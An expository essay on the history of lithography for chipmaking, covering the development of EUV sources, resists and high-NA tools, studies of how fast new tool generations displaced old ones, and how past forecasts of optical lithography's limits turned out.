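Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese telephone company NTT, reported the first EUV images in 1986. According to Naulleau's *EUV Lithography*, their resolution was 4 micrometres, coarser than factory tools could achieve at the time. Kinoshita later recalled, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, that the audience was "highly skeptical". By 1989 his group had printed a half-micrometre pattern, and a group at AT&T reached 50 nanometres the following year. Both groups used synchrotron light and struggled most with the mirrors. Kinoshita (2005) writes that every component had to be accurate to better than a nanometre.

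American researchers met the same disbelief. ASML's *Making EUV* quotes one who felt his audience was "about to skewer" him and vowed never to mention the subject again. A week later Bill Brinkman of Bell Labs called him, and then persuaded the US Department of Energy to fund EUV research at its national laboratories. In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola set up a company, EUV LLC, that paid the laboratories 250 million dollars to continue the research.

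*EUV lithography passes first test* (2002) reports that the laboratories printed patterns with a high-power laser-plasma source for the first time that year. The source used a 500-watt laser, but a production source would need one about 40 times as powerful.

Developers once considered other problems with the EUV source more serious than its power. At a workshop held when the industry was planning EUV for 45-nanometre chips, some 160 participants ranked the source's difficulties. Their list, given in Laser Focus World's *EUV-source power rises*, begins with debris and collector lifetime and puts power fourth. A few years later, the magazine's *Laser-produced plasma presents most viable route to EUV lithography* listed the source, resist and mask as needing significant development.

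The table compares the sources' power with the power needed to print 100 wafers an hour. The power requirements come from Bakshi's handbook, Farrar and colleagues, and Fomenkov and colleagues. The 2010 and 2018 figures for the sources come from ASML.

| Date | Source | Power needed | What held EUV back most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1990 | synchrotron | no settled figure | mirrors |
| mid-2000s | experimental plasma sources | 115 W, for a dose of 5 mJ/cm² | source, resist and mask |
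| 2010 | 1 W, first prototype tool | as above, but rising | source power |
| 2012 | 20 W at chipmakers | about 250 W, for 15 mJ/cm² | source power and downtime |
| 2013 | 50 W in development | as above | source power |
| 2014–2015 | 40 W, later 100 W | about 200 W, for 20 mJ/cm² | source power |
| early 2016 | 210 W for one hour, at the developer | as above | lifetime and reliability |
| 2018 | 250 W, enough for 125 wafers an hour | met | resist noise and cost |

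The EUV source became about 250 times as powerful in eight years, and most of the later increase came from making better use of the laser. In the tools of 2011, the droplet itself completed the laser's cavity, so the laser fired automatically when a droplet arrived. This timed the pulse perfectly, but nobody could control its shape, and only 0.8 per cent of the laser energy became usable EUV light. Engineers then triggered the laser with a separate seed pulse, which allowed more power, and added the pre-pulse, which raised the efficiency to 2.5 per cent. A stronger seed system and better-shaped targets eventually raised the efficiency above 5 per cent. Over the same period, laser power rose only from about 8 kilowatts to somewhat more than 20.

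The power requirement also rose, because the resists needed a higher dose than planned. It would have risen further if the rest of the tool had not improved. To process 100 wafers an hour, the source needed 23 watts per mJ/cm² of dose in the mid-2000s plan, about 17 in the 2012 estimate, and 10 in the 2017 estimate. Faster stages probably account for much of this drop, since they leave more of each wafer's 36 seconds for exposure.

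The light sources had to be reliable as well as powerful. In 2012 they were available only about 70 per cent of the time, and a droplet generator held enough tin for about a week. One collector coating from around 2011 lost a tenth of its reflectivity after 2 billion pulses, or about 11 hours of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses a second. By 2017 Fomenkov and colleagues had reported collectors that lasted more than 100 billion pulses.

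Volume production with EUV began in 2018 or 2019, depending on the account, about a decade later than the mid-2000s plan. Chipmakers used immersion lithography and multiple patterning during the delay. By 2021 they had more than 50 EUV scanners in production, with sources running at 250 watts (Schafgans, Rafac and colleagues, 2021, *Advances toward high power EUV sources for EUVL scanners for HVM*).

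### Too few photons

An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a 193-nanometre photon (92 electronvolts against 6.4), so the same dose contains about a fourteenth as many photons. At 20 mJ/cm², about 14 EUV photons fall on each square nanometre of resist, compared with about 190 at 193 nanometres.

Photons arrive at random. If a patch of resist absorbs N photons on average, the number varies by about √N from one patch to the next, so the relative variation is 1/√N. A patch 5 nanometres square receives about 340 EUV photons at this dose. If the resist absorbs a tenth of them, it absorbs 34, with a variation of 17 per cent. At the same dose of 193-nanometre light, a resist that absorbs a fifth of the photons would absorb about 970 in the same patch, with a variation of 3 per cent.

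Where too few photons land, the edge of a line bulges or a contact hole fails to open. These failures must be rare because a chip has billions of contacts. According to Shintake, large-scale production of logic chips requires fewer than 3 failures per 100 billion contacts.

Chemical amplification cannot solve this, because it multiplies the effect of each photon, and a patch that absorbed too few photons still ends up with too little acid. Letting the acid spread further during the bake evens out the differences between neighbouring patches but blurs the pattern. Chemists call this the trade-off between resolution, line-edge roughness and sensitivity. Improving a resist in two of these usually makes it worse in the third.

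The remaining way to reduce the random variation is to use more light. Halving the variation takes four times the dose, which requires a source four times as powerful if the exposure time is to stay the same. Smaller features also need a higher dose. A contact hole half as wide has a quarter of the area, so it needs four times the dose to receive the same number of photons. A more sensitive resist had almost no drawbacks at 248 nanometres, but in EUV it produces rougher lines, which offset part of the gain in speed. Resist chemistry therefore can't reduce the source power needed by as much as it once did.

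The resist itself also contributes to roughness. According to *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024), its ingredients are unevenly distributed, and this unevenness combines with the photon noise. The high-energy photons also knock electrons loose, which set off further reactions. The paper studies polymers whose units follow an exact, chosen order, which could make the film more uniform.

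Another approach is to make the resist absorb more of the light. The tin oxide resists that Fallica and colleagues measured absorb three to four times as strongly as ordinary ones. A thin film of them absorbs nearly as many photons as an ordinary film would under a source three to four times as bright, which cuts the random variation almost in half. Metal-oxide resists also withstand etching well, so the film can be thinner. Most of them go on as a liquid, but the American equipment maker Lam Research has created a dry version. Its machines deposit the film from a vapour and develop it with gas, so no liquid pulls on the narrow lines and makes them collapse.

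### A thousand watts and a larger aperture

Source power has kept rising. The source for the NXE:3800E, ASML's current 0.33-NA machine, produces 500 watts, according to Hummler, the lead engineer for ASML's recent EUV sources. In April 2025 ASML demonstrated 1,000 watts, largely by raising the droplet rate from 60,000 a second to 100,000, though it expected a commercial version to take "some time". An ASML executive told Reuters in February 2026 that customers should be able to print about 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade, up from 220.

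In *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, van Gerven (2026) writes that the demonstration means source power will not limit throughput, and he expects an eventual 400 to 500 wafers an hour. That rate depends on the dose. ASML's newest machines, the high-NA tools with a numerical aperture of 0.55, print features 1.7 times finer. Putting the same number of photons on each of those features would require about 2.8 times the dose, which exceeds the doubling of source power from 500 to 1,000 watts.

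The high-NA tools keep the tin source, the vacuum and the type of mirror, but their larger aperture causes a problem at the mask. It widens the cones of light arriving at and leaving the mask, and at the usual fourfold reduction the two would overlap. The designers avoided this by shrinking the image eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other. As a result, a standard 6-inch mask covers only half the usual exposure field. A larger chip needs two exposures that join exactly at the seam, a technique called stitching.

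Masks twice as long would remove the seam, but the machines that write, inspect, clean and carry masks would all have to change. ASML (2026) announced in September that it and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC were aiming for a 12-inch mask pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. The company said Intel had been pressing for the larger format for more than three years.

Intel was the first to sell logic chips made in volume with high-NA tools. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reported in July that Intel uses them for certain layers of some Panther Lake processors, with yields that match those of the older EUV machines. Intel can also print those layers on the older machines, so this shows that the new ones work in a factory but doesn't yet show that any product needs them.

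Other chipmakers are following more slowly. Samsung plans to make memory chips in volume with high-NA tools by 2028, according to ASML (2026), and TrendForce reports the same goal for Samsung's Korean rival SK hynix. TSMC intends to start in 2030. *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV* (van Gerven, 2026) describes this as a marked shift for a company that had played down the technology for years.

By September 2026, ten high-NA EUV machines were running at four customers and had exposed more than 1.35 million wafers, according to ASML figures reported in IT之家's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026). The latest model processes 135 wafers an hour. The high-NA machines are available 84 per cent of the time, already better than the 70 per cent of the EUV sources of 2012.

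Cost is now the main objection to high-NA EUV, as Huang (2026) argues in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*. Lapedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, gives a price of about 400 million dollars per machine. The research firm Futurum estimates in *Will Intel Foundry’s High-NA EUV Lead Compound Into a 14A Advantage?* (2026) that a high-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as an ordinary EUV one. According to Malik in *The Future Of EUV*, Intel has found that a single high-NA exposure can replace three. On those figures, high-NA costs slightly less where it replaces three exposures and more where it replaces two, before counting the savings on etching and extra masks. The alternative is multiple patterning, which also kept immersion lithography in use while EUV was late.

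### What a further step would replace

Some researchers want to make the same light with less power. The 2026 paper *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* identifies the two most important figures as the share of the laser's energy that becomes usable EUV light and the amount of electricity the laser needs. Carbon dioxide lasers, which operate at 10.6 micrometres, convert their energy into EUV light efficiently. But in simulations by Hemminga and Versolato (2022), reported in *Characterization of plasmas driven by laser wavelengths in the 1.064-10.6 μm range*, conversion was most efficient near 4 micrometres, so a different laser might eventually do better.

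Shintake proposes using fewer mirrors instead, with two to light the mask and two to project the image. About 18 per cent of the light would get through, rather than 1.3 per cent, so a 20-watt source, which would have been available in 2012, could print 100 wafers an hour. But the numerical aperture is only 0.2 for a field 20 millimetres wide, so the system cannot print lines narrower than about 24 nanometres. The light also has to pass through holes in the mirrors, which block part of the image. The design has only been simulated, but it shows how much of the demand for power came from the choice of optics.

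ASML favours an even larger aperture for finer patterns. Its engineers have presented a design with an NA of 0.75 that would reuse much of the high-NA machine. Jos Benschop, the company's head of technology, expects the industry to need it in the second half of the 2030s, according to Malik.

The alternative is a shorter wavelength, usually about 6.7 nanometres. Molybdenum and silicon do not make good mirrors at that wavelength, and tin is not the best fuel, so developers would need new mirror materials and a new fuel. Resists would also need a higher dose of light. *Evaluation of X-ray/EUV Nanolithography Facility at AS Through Wavefront Propagation Simulations* (2023) gives a rule of thumb that the required dose rises in inverse proportion to the wavelength. Halving the wavelength would then double the dose, but each photon would also carry twice the energy, so the resist would receive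 the same number of photons to define smaller features.

Money overcame the obstacles to EUV, with help from other technologies. SPIE counts more than 30 years of work, billions of dollars and thousands of engineers and scientists. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to help pay for ASML's research, and the next year ASML bought Cymer, which was building the light source. Synchrotrons let teams improve mirrors and resists while that source was still far too weak, and multiple patterning gave chipmakers products to sell until EUV was ready. The potential gain was also unusually large. EUV shortened the wavelength by 93 per cent, and its backers stayed through a decade of delay. The 157-nanometre programme, which shortened it by only 19 per cent, lost its backers after a few years of trouble.

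Even so, the number of companies able to make such a change shrank, and only ASML sells EUV exposure tools. The analyst Dan Hutcheson recalls that the others who had wanted EUV "died in the funding desert" and that ASML joined reluctantly. A move to 6.7 nanometres would again require new mirrors, a new source and new resists but would only halve the wavelength, so it looks less worthwhile than EUV was. A larger aperture offers a smaller improvement but keeps most of the existing parts.

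Hutcheson (2026), in *Are there no more wavelengths?*, reports that lithographers at their main conference that year were openly asking whether EUV would be the last wavelength. He had considered shorter wavelengths almost a joke, but after hearing the talks he was no longer sure. One proposal there, from the Norwegian company Lace Lithography, was to print with beams of helium atoms instead of light. Both helium-atom printing and shorter wavelengths still lack most of the infrastructure a factory would need.

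## Comparing ten generations of lithography tools

157-nanometre and EUV lithography show how a late part can delay a whole generation of tools, but these cases may not be typical. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor, the management researchers who credited calcium fluoride with rescuing the 193-nanometre lens, studied all ten new types of exposure tool that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. Each could print finer lines than the tool chipmakers mostly bought at the time. Some outsold the older tool within two years, others took 11, and three never did.

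To explain the difference, Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, interviewed 32 experts from toolmakers, chipmakers, suppliers and consultancies, most of whom had spent more than 20 years in the industry. They obtained sales figures from the firm VLSI Research and collected published specifications for the tools every major maker had sold since 1973. They measured the speed of each change as the number of years from a new tool's first commercial sale until its annual market share passed that of the previously dominant tool.

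### What the new tool needed and what the old one had left

A toolmaker can finish and sell a machine before chipmakers have a mask and a resist to suit it. Adner and Kapoor therefore measured how much new mask and resist work each generation needed. They counted articles about mask and resist problems in *Solid State Technology*, the leading trade journal, published no later than five years after the tool went on sale. The average was 4.6 articles per generation. They rated the need as high for the five generations above that average, which used electron beams, X-rays, and light of 248, 193 and 157 nanometres.

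The second measure is how much the old type of tool could still improve. It compares the finest resolution that type offered in the year its challenger arrived with the finest that any later version reached. The resolution formula then shows how much of the gain came from numerical aperture (NA) and how much from k1.

Steppers for 436, 365 and 248 nanometres all improved a great deal after their successors went on sale, but the three earliest types of tool could not. Contact printers pressed the mask against the wafer and proximity printers held it a tiny distance away, so neither had a lens to improve. Projection scanners such as IBM's Micraligns used mirrors and could hardly exceed an NA of 0.167. All three types also printed the mask at full size, so finer lines on the chip required equally fine lines on the mask.

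The table lists the ten contests roughly in order of launch.

| New tool | Tool it challenged | New mask and resist work | Room to improve the old tool | Years to outsell it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity printer | contact printer | low | low | 2 |
| Projection scanner | proximity printer | low | low | 2 |
| Electron-beam writer | projection scanner | high | low | never |
| X-ray printer | projection scanner | high | low | never |
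| 436 nm stepper | projection scanner | low | low | 5 |
| 365 nm stepper | 436 nm | low | high | 7 |
| 248 nm | 365 nm | high | high | 11 |
| 193 nm, dry | 248 nm | high | high | 11 |
| 157 nm | 193 nm, dry | high | high | never |
| 193 nm, immersion | 193 nm, dry | low | low | 4 |

The new tool took about three years on average when both measures were low, and either took 11 years or failed when both were high. Neither measure alone explains these differences. The 365-nanometre stepper needed little from masks and resists but still took seven years, because the 436-nanometre stepper kept improving. The projection scanner had little room to improve, yet electron beams and X-rays did not displace it because they were not ready.

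Chipmakers and toolmakers had expected faster changes. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that the industry typically planned for a new technology to reach the mainstream in three to five years. Only four of the ten technologies did so.

### The weakest link, and a rival that kept improving

Nikon sold the first 365-nanometre steppers in 1985. Its competitor Canon worked on larger lenses for 436-nanometre machines instead. The 365-nanometre steppers took the lead in 1991, after machines of the older type had stopped improving.

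The resist was also a problem at 248 nanometres. Adner and Kapoor counted the papers about resists for this wavelength at the field's main conference. The first appeared in 1984, four years before the first tool sale, which they date to 1988. The number of papers peaked in 1994, and tool sales took off as it declined. This fits the history of the resist. IBM was using a 248-nanometre resist in production by 1986, but chemists did not publish the basis for resists that tolerate factory air until 1993.

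Meanwhile, mask designers had improved the old tools. A phase-shift mask delays the light passing through some of its openings by half a wavelength, so that light from neighbouring openings cancels out in the gap between them. These masks let 365-nanometre steppers print lines of 350 nanometres instead of 500, enough to fit about twice as many features into the same area. The new machines therefore had to outperform much better steppers than those of 1988.

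The decline in papers doesn't prove that the resist had been holding back sales. Chemists may have moved on to 193 nanometres, or stopped publishing once they had products to sell. Cost also affected sales, because memory makers kept their lamps as long as they were cheaper.

In their earlier article in Semiconductor Digest, Kapoor and Adner concluded that progress of the whole system "is regulated by the progress of the weakest link". A better laser does little for a generation of tools whose resist is late. They later suggested that forecasters can use the slowest part to rule out arrival dates that are too early, though not to predict when a technology will arrive. Their example was the hydrogen car, which cannot replace petrol cars until there are places to fill it, however good its fuel cell becomes.

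Many in the industry considered the mask the limiting part of X-ray lithography, according to Semiconductor Digest. The mask's pattern had to be the same size as the printed one, and ordinary mask glass did not work with X-rays. The replacement materials, such as silicon carbide with tantalum, were not rigid enough.

Electron beams fit the rule less well. They draw the pattern directly on the resist and need no mask, but a single wafer could take up to ten hours. In that time, one of IBM's Micraligns could print a thousand wafers. A better resist would have helped, but much of the problem was in the tool, which is left out of the count of mask and resist articles.

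The weakest-link rule is also too strict for parts that can make up for one another, as IBM's resist did for a dim lamp.

### How far to trust ten cases

The new tool took the lead in seven of the ten contests. The years it needed follow the order of the study's groups without overlap: 2, 2, 4 and 5 in one group, 7 in the next, and 11 and 11 in a third. If the groups were unrelated to speed, this order would occur in about one in 105 random arrangements. The result is weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers had sorted the tools before the outcomes were known, because they and their experts already knew which ones had been slow.

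Most of the pattern could also be explained more simply if each change was at least as hard as the one before. In order of launch, the first six successful tools took 2, 2, 5, 7, 11 and 11 years, and in 2007 the authors themselves described a trend of growing difficulties and longer delays. Immersion broke that trend by taking only four years, as their framework would predict for a tool that reused most existing masks and resists. This is strong evidence for the framework, but it comes from a single case.

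The measure of the old tool's potential is the weakest part of the study's design, because it is based on how much the tool did improve, which nobody could know in advance. It may also confuse cause and effect, since engineers have more time and more reason to improve an old tool when the new one is late. A slow transition can therefore produce the "high" rating that is supposed to explain it. Adner and Kapoor concede that their measure ignores engineers' decisions to keep improving the old tool, but reply that their experts agreed on the tools' real limits. This reply is convincing for the low ratings, because a contact printer has no lens and a dry lens cannot exceed a numerical aperture of 1, but the high ratings are more doubtful.

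Counting articles is a rough way to measure difficulty, since editors also print articles on fashionable topics. A related study compared the counts with a summary of each generation's problems that its interviewees had checked. The correlations were between 0.83 and 0.92, so the counts at least match what people in the industry remember.

Reducing the counts to "high" or "low" loses more information. The 436-nanometre stepper is rated low, although it needed a new novolac-based resist and the authors had called its challenges "significant" in 2007. Rating it high would make it a tool that had a difficult start but competed with an older technology with little room left to improve. At five years, it was the slowest of the four fast changes, so the general pattern would still hold, but the groups would no longer be neatly separated.

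The dates are uncertain too. In the later study, 248-nanometre tools took 11 years to become dominant, compared with 12 in the 2007 article. For projection scanners, the figures are two and four years respectively. One of the papers dates the first 248-nanometre sale to 1986 in a table and to 1988 in the text. These discrepancies don't change which tools became dominant quickly and which slowly, but differences of a year or two mean little.

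An appendix adds ten more comparisons between new tools and older rivals that still had at least a tenth of the market. For example, 248-nanometre tools took 5 years to overtake projection scanners, 8 to overtake 436-nanometre steppers and 11 to overtake 365-nanometre steppers. These three results are not independent, because they compare the same rising sales curve with three others, and the oldest rival was naturally the first to fall behind.

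Studying a single industry helps because its customers wanted much the same thing throughout. Across 90 tools, resolution alone accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in price, and a tool that printed lines half as wide cost about 2.2 times as much. A loss of interest in finer lines therefore probably does not explain why chipmakers were slow to adopt some tools. But the results may not apply to industries where buyers' wishes change.

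The study also measures delays only from a tool's first commercial sale, so it misses earlier ones. Source and lens problems mostly hold up a tool before that sale, while mask and resist problems can continue long after it. The study is therefore good evidence about masks and resists but provides much less evidence about light sources, which held back EUV for years. The sample also excludes technologies that never went on sale, such as ion-beam lithography.

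### Who gained from being first

A late mask or resist also affects which toolmakers profit, and therefore how eager they are to be early. In *Value Creation in Innovation Ecosystems* (2008, published in a journal in 2010), Adner and Kapoor followed all 33 firms that sold lithography tools for chipmaking between 1962 and 2005. Their data cover nine generations and include 676 yearly figures for a firm's share of a generation's sales. This time they counted articles about sources and lenses separately from those about masks and resists.

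Firms that entered a generation early generally won a larger market share. When all the component technologies were of average difficulty, each year of delay was associated with a share about 15 per cent smaller. When the source and lens were especially difficult, the reduction was about 23 per cent. The study's explanation is that the first firm learns a great deal by solving such problems with its suppliers, and that rivals find this knowledge hard to copy.

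Mask and resist problems had the opposite effect. They keep customers from using the new machine, so the first firm sells few machines and learns slowly while its rivals catch up. In the paper's model, the advantage of being first disappears when these problems are severe and the source and lens are easy.

Kapoor described this result to Knowledge at Wharton as a "significant first mover disadvantage", while Tuck School of Business' *Upstream, Downstream in an Innovation Ecosystem* describes the first mover advantage as entirely eliminated. The model's coefficients support the second account, because the estimated effect of a year's delay in that situation is almost exactly zero.

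A toolmaker that expects resists to be late has less reason to hurry, which could slow progress. However, the deep-ultraviolet generations had serious problems of both kinds, and when both are well above average, the same coefficients still give a penalty of about 19 per cent for each year of delay. Toolmakers therefore probably still had an incentive to be early at 248 and 193 nanometres, even though the market took 11 years to follow.

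### What the lens and the resist each contributed

In *Moore's Law* (2002), Ralph Dammel, a resist chemist at AZ Electronic Materials, compared improvements in resists and lenses by expressing both as gains in numerical aperture (NA). On the same 365-nanometre stepper, with an NA of 0.54, the resists and processes of 1984 printed lines of 0.5 to 0.6 micrometres, and those of 1996 printed lines of 0.3 micrometres. Matching the 1996 result with the older resist would have required a lens with an NA of 0.99, so Dammel credited resists with a gain of 0.45, or 0.037 a year. Over the same period, the NA of actual lenses rose from 0.32 to 0.63, or 0.026 a year.

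By this measure, resists contributed about 1.4 times as much as lenses, and Dammel found similar ratios at 248 and 193 nanometres. But the terms in the resolution formula multiply, so it makes more sense to compare ratios than differences. In Dammel's figures, the better resist made lines about 1.8 times narrower, and the better lens made them about 2.0 times narrower, which puts the lens ahead. Since the ranking depends on the method of comparison, the safe conclusion is that the two contributed about equally. Over the longer period from the first steppers to 2010, the gains from NA and k1 were also almost equal, although k1 covers more than the resist.

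By the same figures, improving the lens and resist together would narrow the printed lines more than improving either alone. With 365-nanometre light, the 1984 lens and resist would print lines about 0.92 micrometres wide. Replacing only the resist with the 1996 version reduces the width to 0.51 micrometres, and replacing only the lens reduces it to 0.47. Replacing both reduces it to 0.26.

Spending was far less equal. Dammel estimated that developing exposure tools for a new wavelength cost 1.5 to 2.5 billion dollars, and that developing the resists for 248 nanometres probably cost less than a tenth as much. He concluded that money spent on resists was 10 to 20 times as effective. He admits to being biased, and his figures seem to leave out the early work at chipmakers such as IBM, which he says produced most of the key advances. An average over past spending also does not show what another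 million dollars would achieve, which may be very little if the resist cannot be used until a suitable lens is ready.

Dammel's worry about the future is better supported. Many of the chipmakers' research groups had closed or changed direction by 2002, and resist suppliers were too small to replace them. Resists, the part of the system with the least money, could then limit progress for reasons unrelated to chemistry.

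### Why slow replacement did not mean slow progress

Chips kept improving during both of the 11-year changes, largely because the old tools kept improving. Under the American industry's 1991 roadmap, a shared plan for future chip generations, 248-nanometre tools were due to reach their limit in 1996, with lines 250 nanometres wide. Tools for 193 nanometres were supposed to take over then, but their resists were late. The industry moved research money back to the older wavelength, and later roadmaps lowered its expected limit to 150 nanometres and then 130. Chipmakers reached 130 nanometres in 2001 and could fit 3.7 times as many features in the same area as at 250.

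Adner and Kapoor call such a shift a "last resort", because the industry made it together when the new technology failed to arrive. Canon, by contrast, worked on 436-nanometre lenses to get more out of a product it already sold. Research on calcium fluoride for the failed 157-nanometre generation also led to better lenses for 193 nanometres.

Market share also exaggerates the delay. A chip has many layers, and only the densest need the newest tools, so a factory can print its finest patterns at a new wavelength while still buying more old machines than new ones. Chipmakers were using 193-nanometre light widely from about 2003, but by the study's count, sales of those tools did not overtake sales of older ones until about 2007.

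Each new generation of tools was likely to be late because any one of its many parts could delay it, but having many parts also gave engineers several ways to improve the generation they had. The real danger is having a new tool that is not ready and an old one that cannot be improved. An industry in that position may stagnate, according to the paper.

In the late 1970s, projection scanners were near their limit, and neither electron beams nor X-rays could replace them. The 436-nanometre stepper made further progress possible. It shrank the mask's image five or ten times, so its masks didn't have to be as precise as those used in scanners. It went on sale in 1978, the same year as the first X-ray printers.

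EUV arrived too late to be included in the study, but its long delay put chipmakers in a similar position. Immersion tools had little room left to improve, judged by their specifications as in the study. Multiple patterning still let chipmakers print finer lines with them.

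## How forecasts of lithography's limits turned out

Since at least 1975, engineers have tried to predict the limits of optical lithography and what would replace it. Enough time has passed to compare their forecasts with what happened.

### A limit of 1.4 micrometres

The management researcher Rebecca Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the exposure-tool industry in 1987 and 1988. Her 1994 paper, *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructs how experts of the late 1970s calculated a limit for optical lithography. Using the resolution formula, they multiplied a k1 of 1 by a wavelength of 240 nanometres, the shortest they thought practical, and divided by a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.167, which gives about 1.44 micrometres. (Henderson calls this light the "i-line", but the i-line is 365 nanometres, which would give a limit of 2.2 micrometres.) Hardin's *Lasers in lithography*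 gives a similar figure, 1.25 micrometres, for the limit scientists believed in during the 1970s.

The NA of 0.167 had two justifications. It was about the most that the mirror scanners of the time could reach. Chipmakers also wanted a depth of focus three times as large as the resolution. Setting the formula for depth equal to three times the formula for resolution gives:

k2 × wavelength / NA² = 3 × k1 × wavelength / NA

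The wavelength cancels out, which leaves NA = k2 / (3 × k1). With a k2 of 0.5 and a k1 of 1, the largest useful NA is 0.167. A lens with a higher NA therefore seemed pointless, and a shorter wavelength seemed to be the only way to print smaller features.

If chipmakers accept a depth of focus equal to the resolution, the 3 in that formula becomes a 1 and the largest useful NA rises to 0.5. In the table, only one assumption changes at a time.

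| Change | k1 | NA | Limit at 240 nm | Who made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.167 | 1.44 µm | |
| larger NA | 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 µm | lens makers, and chipmakers who learned to work with less depth of focus |
| lower k1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 µm | resist suppliers, and chipmakers with better process control |

Steppers used glass lenses instead of mirrors. Nikon and Canon entered the business in the early 1980s with long experience in optics, and Western rivals took years to match their lens designs. Chipmakers had to work with a depth of focus of 0.48 micrometres instead of 4.3. By the early 1990s, better resists, alignment and process control had brought k1 down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research.

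The original values were realistic for the machines that specialists knew. Henderson argues that toolmakers had spent so long refining one design that they no longer noticed their assumptions about lenses, resists and customers. Putting those values into a formula made the result look like a law of physics. Many also believed that every technology has a life cycle, in which progress slows as a design nears its natural limit. Exposure tools seemed to fit, because each improvement cost more than the last. Henderson adds that if X-rays had replaced optical lithography on schedule, its end would have looked predictable from the formula.

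The experts were roughly right about the mirror scanner, whose numerical aperture never rose above about 0.18, but they wrongly treated that machine's limit as the limit of optical lithography.

### Later limits

Lin's *Marching of the microlithography horses* cites a 1975 paper that put the practical limit of optical lithography at about 5 micrometres. Lin thinks this estimate was for printers with a large gap between the mask and the wafer. Even printers of that general type later reached 2 micrometres.

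Lin made the same kind of mistake himself. In 1987 he wrote that 0.18 micrometres was "not impossible", which seemed bold when factories were printing 0.75-micrometre features, and he later lowered the figure to 0.13. He had assumed an NA of 0.65 and a required depth of focus of 0.65 micrometres. Lens makers went well beyond that NA, and chemical-mechanical polishing cut the required depth to less than 0.2 micrometres. Lin was one of optical lithography's strongest supporters, so a preference for a rival technology cannot explain his overly cautious limits.

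By 1994, according to Henderson, industry experts put the limit of optical lithography at about 0.2 micrometres, which implied that it would no longer be used for the most advanced chips within three or four years. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, doubted that conventional optics would work comfortably at 0.18 micrometres and saw no way to take it further. He admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level", but thought the materials posed a more fundamental problem this time.

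Four years later, *Optical lithography to 2000 and beyond* (Burggraaf, 1999) listed seven companies, including IBM, Samsung and Texas Instruments, that were already printing 0.18-micrometre features with 248-nanometre tools. Chipmakers reached 0.13 micrometres in 2001. Immersion tools eventually printed lines of about 38 nanometres in a single exposure, about 37 times finer than the limit of the late 1970s. The larger NA accounts for a factor of 8.1 of this improvement and the lower k1 for a factor of 3.7. The wavelength, which the experts had expected to matter most, contributed only a factor of 1.2, falling from their 240 nanometres to 193.

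The minimum k1 of 0.25 for a single exposure did hold as a limit, and it doesn't depend on the quality of the lens or resist. The limits that failed came from the same formula, but used the performance that particular parts had at the time.

### Successors that were always seven years away

Experts who underestimated optical lithography also tended to overestimate its rivals. In 1977 a trade journal called the electron beam "Now a Practical LSI Production Tool" (LSI, or large-scale integration, meant chips with thousands of components). In 1982 another called X-ray lithography "Optical's Heir". IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, according to Henderson, but neither technology replaced optical lithography.

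These two errors were connected, because each improvement in optical lithography meant that X-ray tools had to print finer lines, which made their full-size masks harder to produce. Designers of the first X-ray tools aimed for lines of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, which would have been enough if optical lithography had stopped improving at 1.4. By 1994 an X-ray tool had to print lines of about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying.

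Rothschild, whose laboratory had worked on several of these technologies, describes how recent successes also made people too optimistic. The success of 193-nanometre light made 157 nanometres look like the natural next step, and the success of immersion in water made liquids with a higher refractive index look like the next step too. Both failed, and Rothschild concludes that extending a recent success is not necessarily a winning strategy.

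Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography eventually succeeded, but much later than planned. *Lithography* (2001), a chapter of the industry's International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, listed EUV as an option for chips due in 2007 and 2010. According to the trade blog SemiWiki, industry forecasts made in 2003 gave 2009 as the date for EUV, and the date moved to 2011 in the 2005 forecasts and 2013 in the 2006 forecasts. An Intel plan from 2003, described in Microprocessor Report, also scheduled EUV for 2009, possibly with some earlier use.

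The forecasts from 2003 to 2006 all put EUV six or seven years away. SPIE's *FAB Expectations* repeats a similar joke among lithographers about the older technology, that the death of optical lithography is always seven years away. By 2010 the delay had forced the roadmap's editors to add backup plans, according to *ITRS 2010* (Peters, 2010). EUV went into volume production in 2018 or 2019, so even the date forecast in 2006 was at least five years too early.

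| Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | optics will stop at about 5 µm | 0.75 µm in factories by 1987 | too pessimistic |
| late 1970s | optics will stop at about 1.4 µm | as above | too pessimistic |
| late 1970s | X-rays or electron beams will replace optics within about a decade | neither did | too optimistic |
| 1987 | optics may reach 0.18 µm | 0.038 µm in one exposure | too pessimistic |
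| 1994 | optics will stop at about 0.2 µm | 0.13 µm in 2001 | too pessimistic |
| 1997 | deep ultraviolet will end in 2001, at 150 nm | still in use, at 38 nm | too pessimistic |
| 1999 | 157 nm will enter production in 2005 | abandoned | too optimistic |
| 2001 | 45 nm lines will arrive in 2010, without optics | arrived by 2010, with optics | right date, wrong tool |
| 2003 | EUV will arrive in 2009 | 2018 or 2019 | too optimistic |
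| 2006 | EUV will arrive in 2013 | 2018 or 2019 | too optimistic |

### How a roadmap can help to make itself true

Several of these forecasts come from roadmaps that the industry also used as plans. The American Semiconductor Industry Association published its first roadmap in 1992 and new editions in 1994, 1997, 1999 and 2001 (Shelden, 2002, *Review of the 2001 ITRS update*). The roadmap became international when chipmaking associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined. MicroDesign Resources (2000) describes Sematech, the consortium that maintained it, as a group of 13 companies at the centre of the industry's work on new manufacturing processes.

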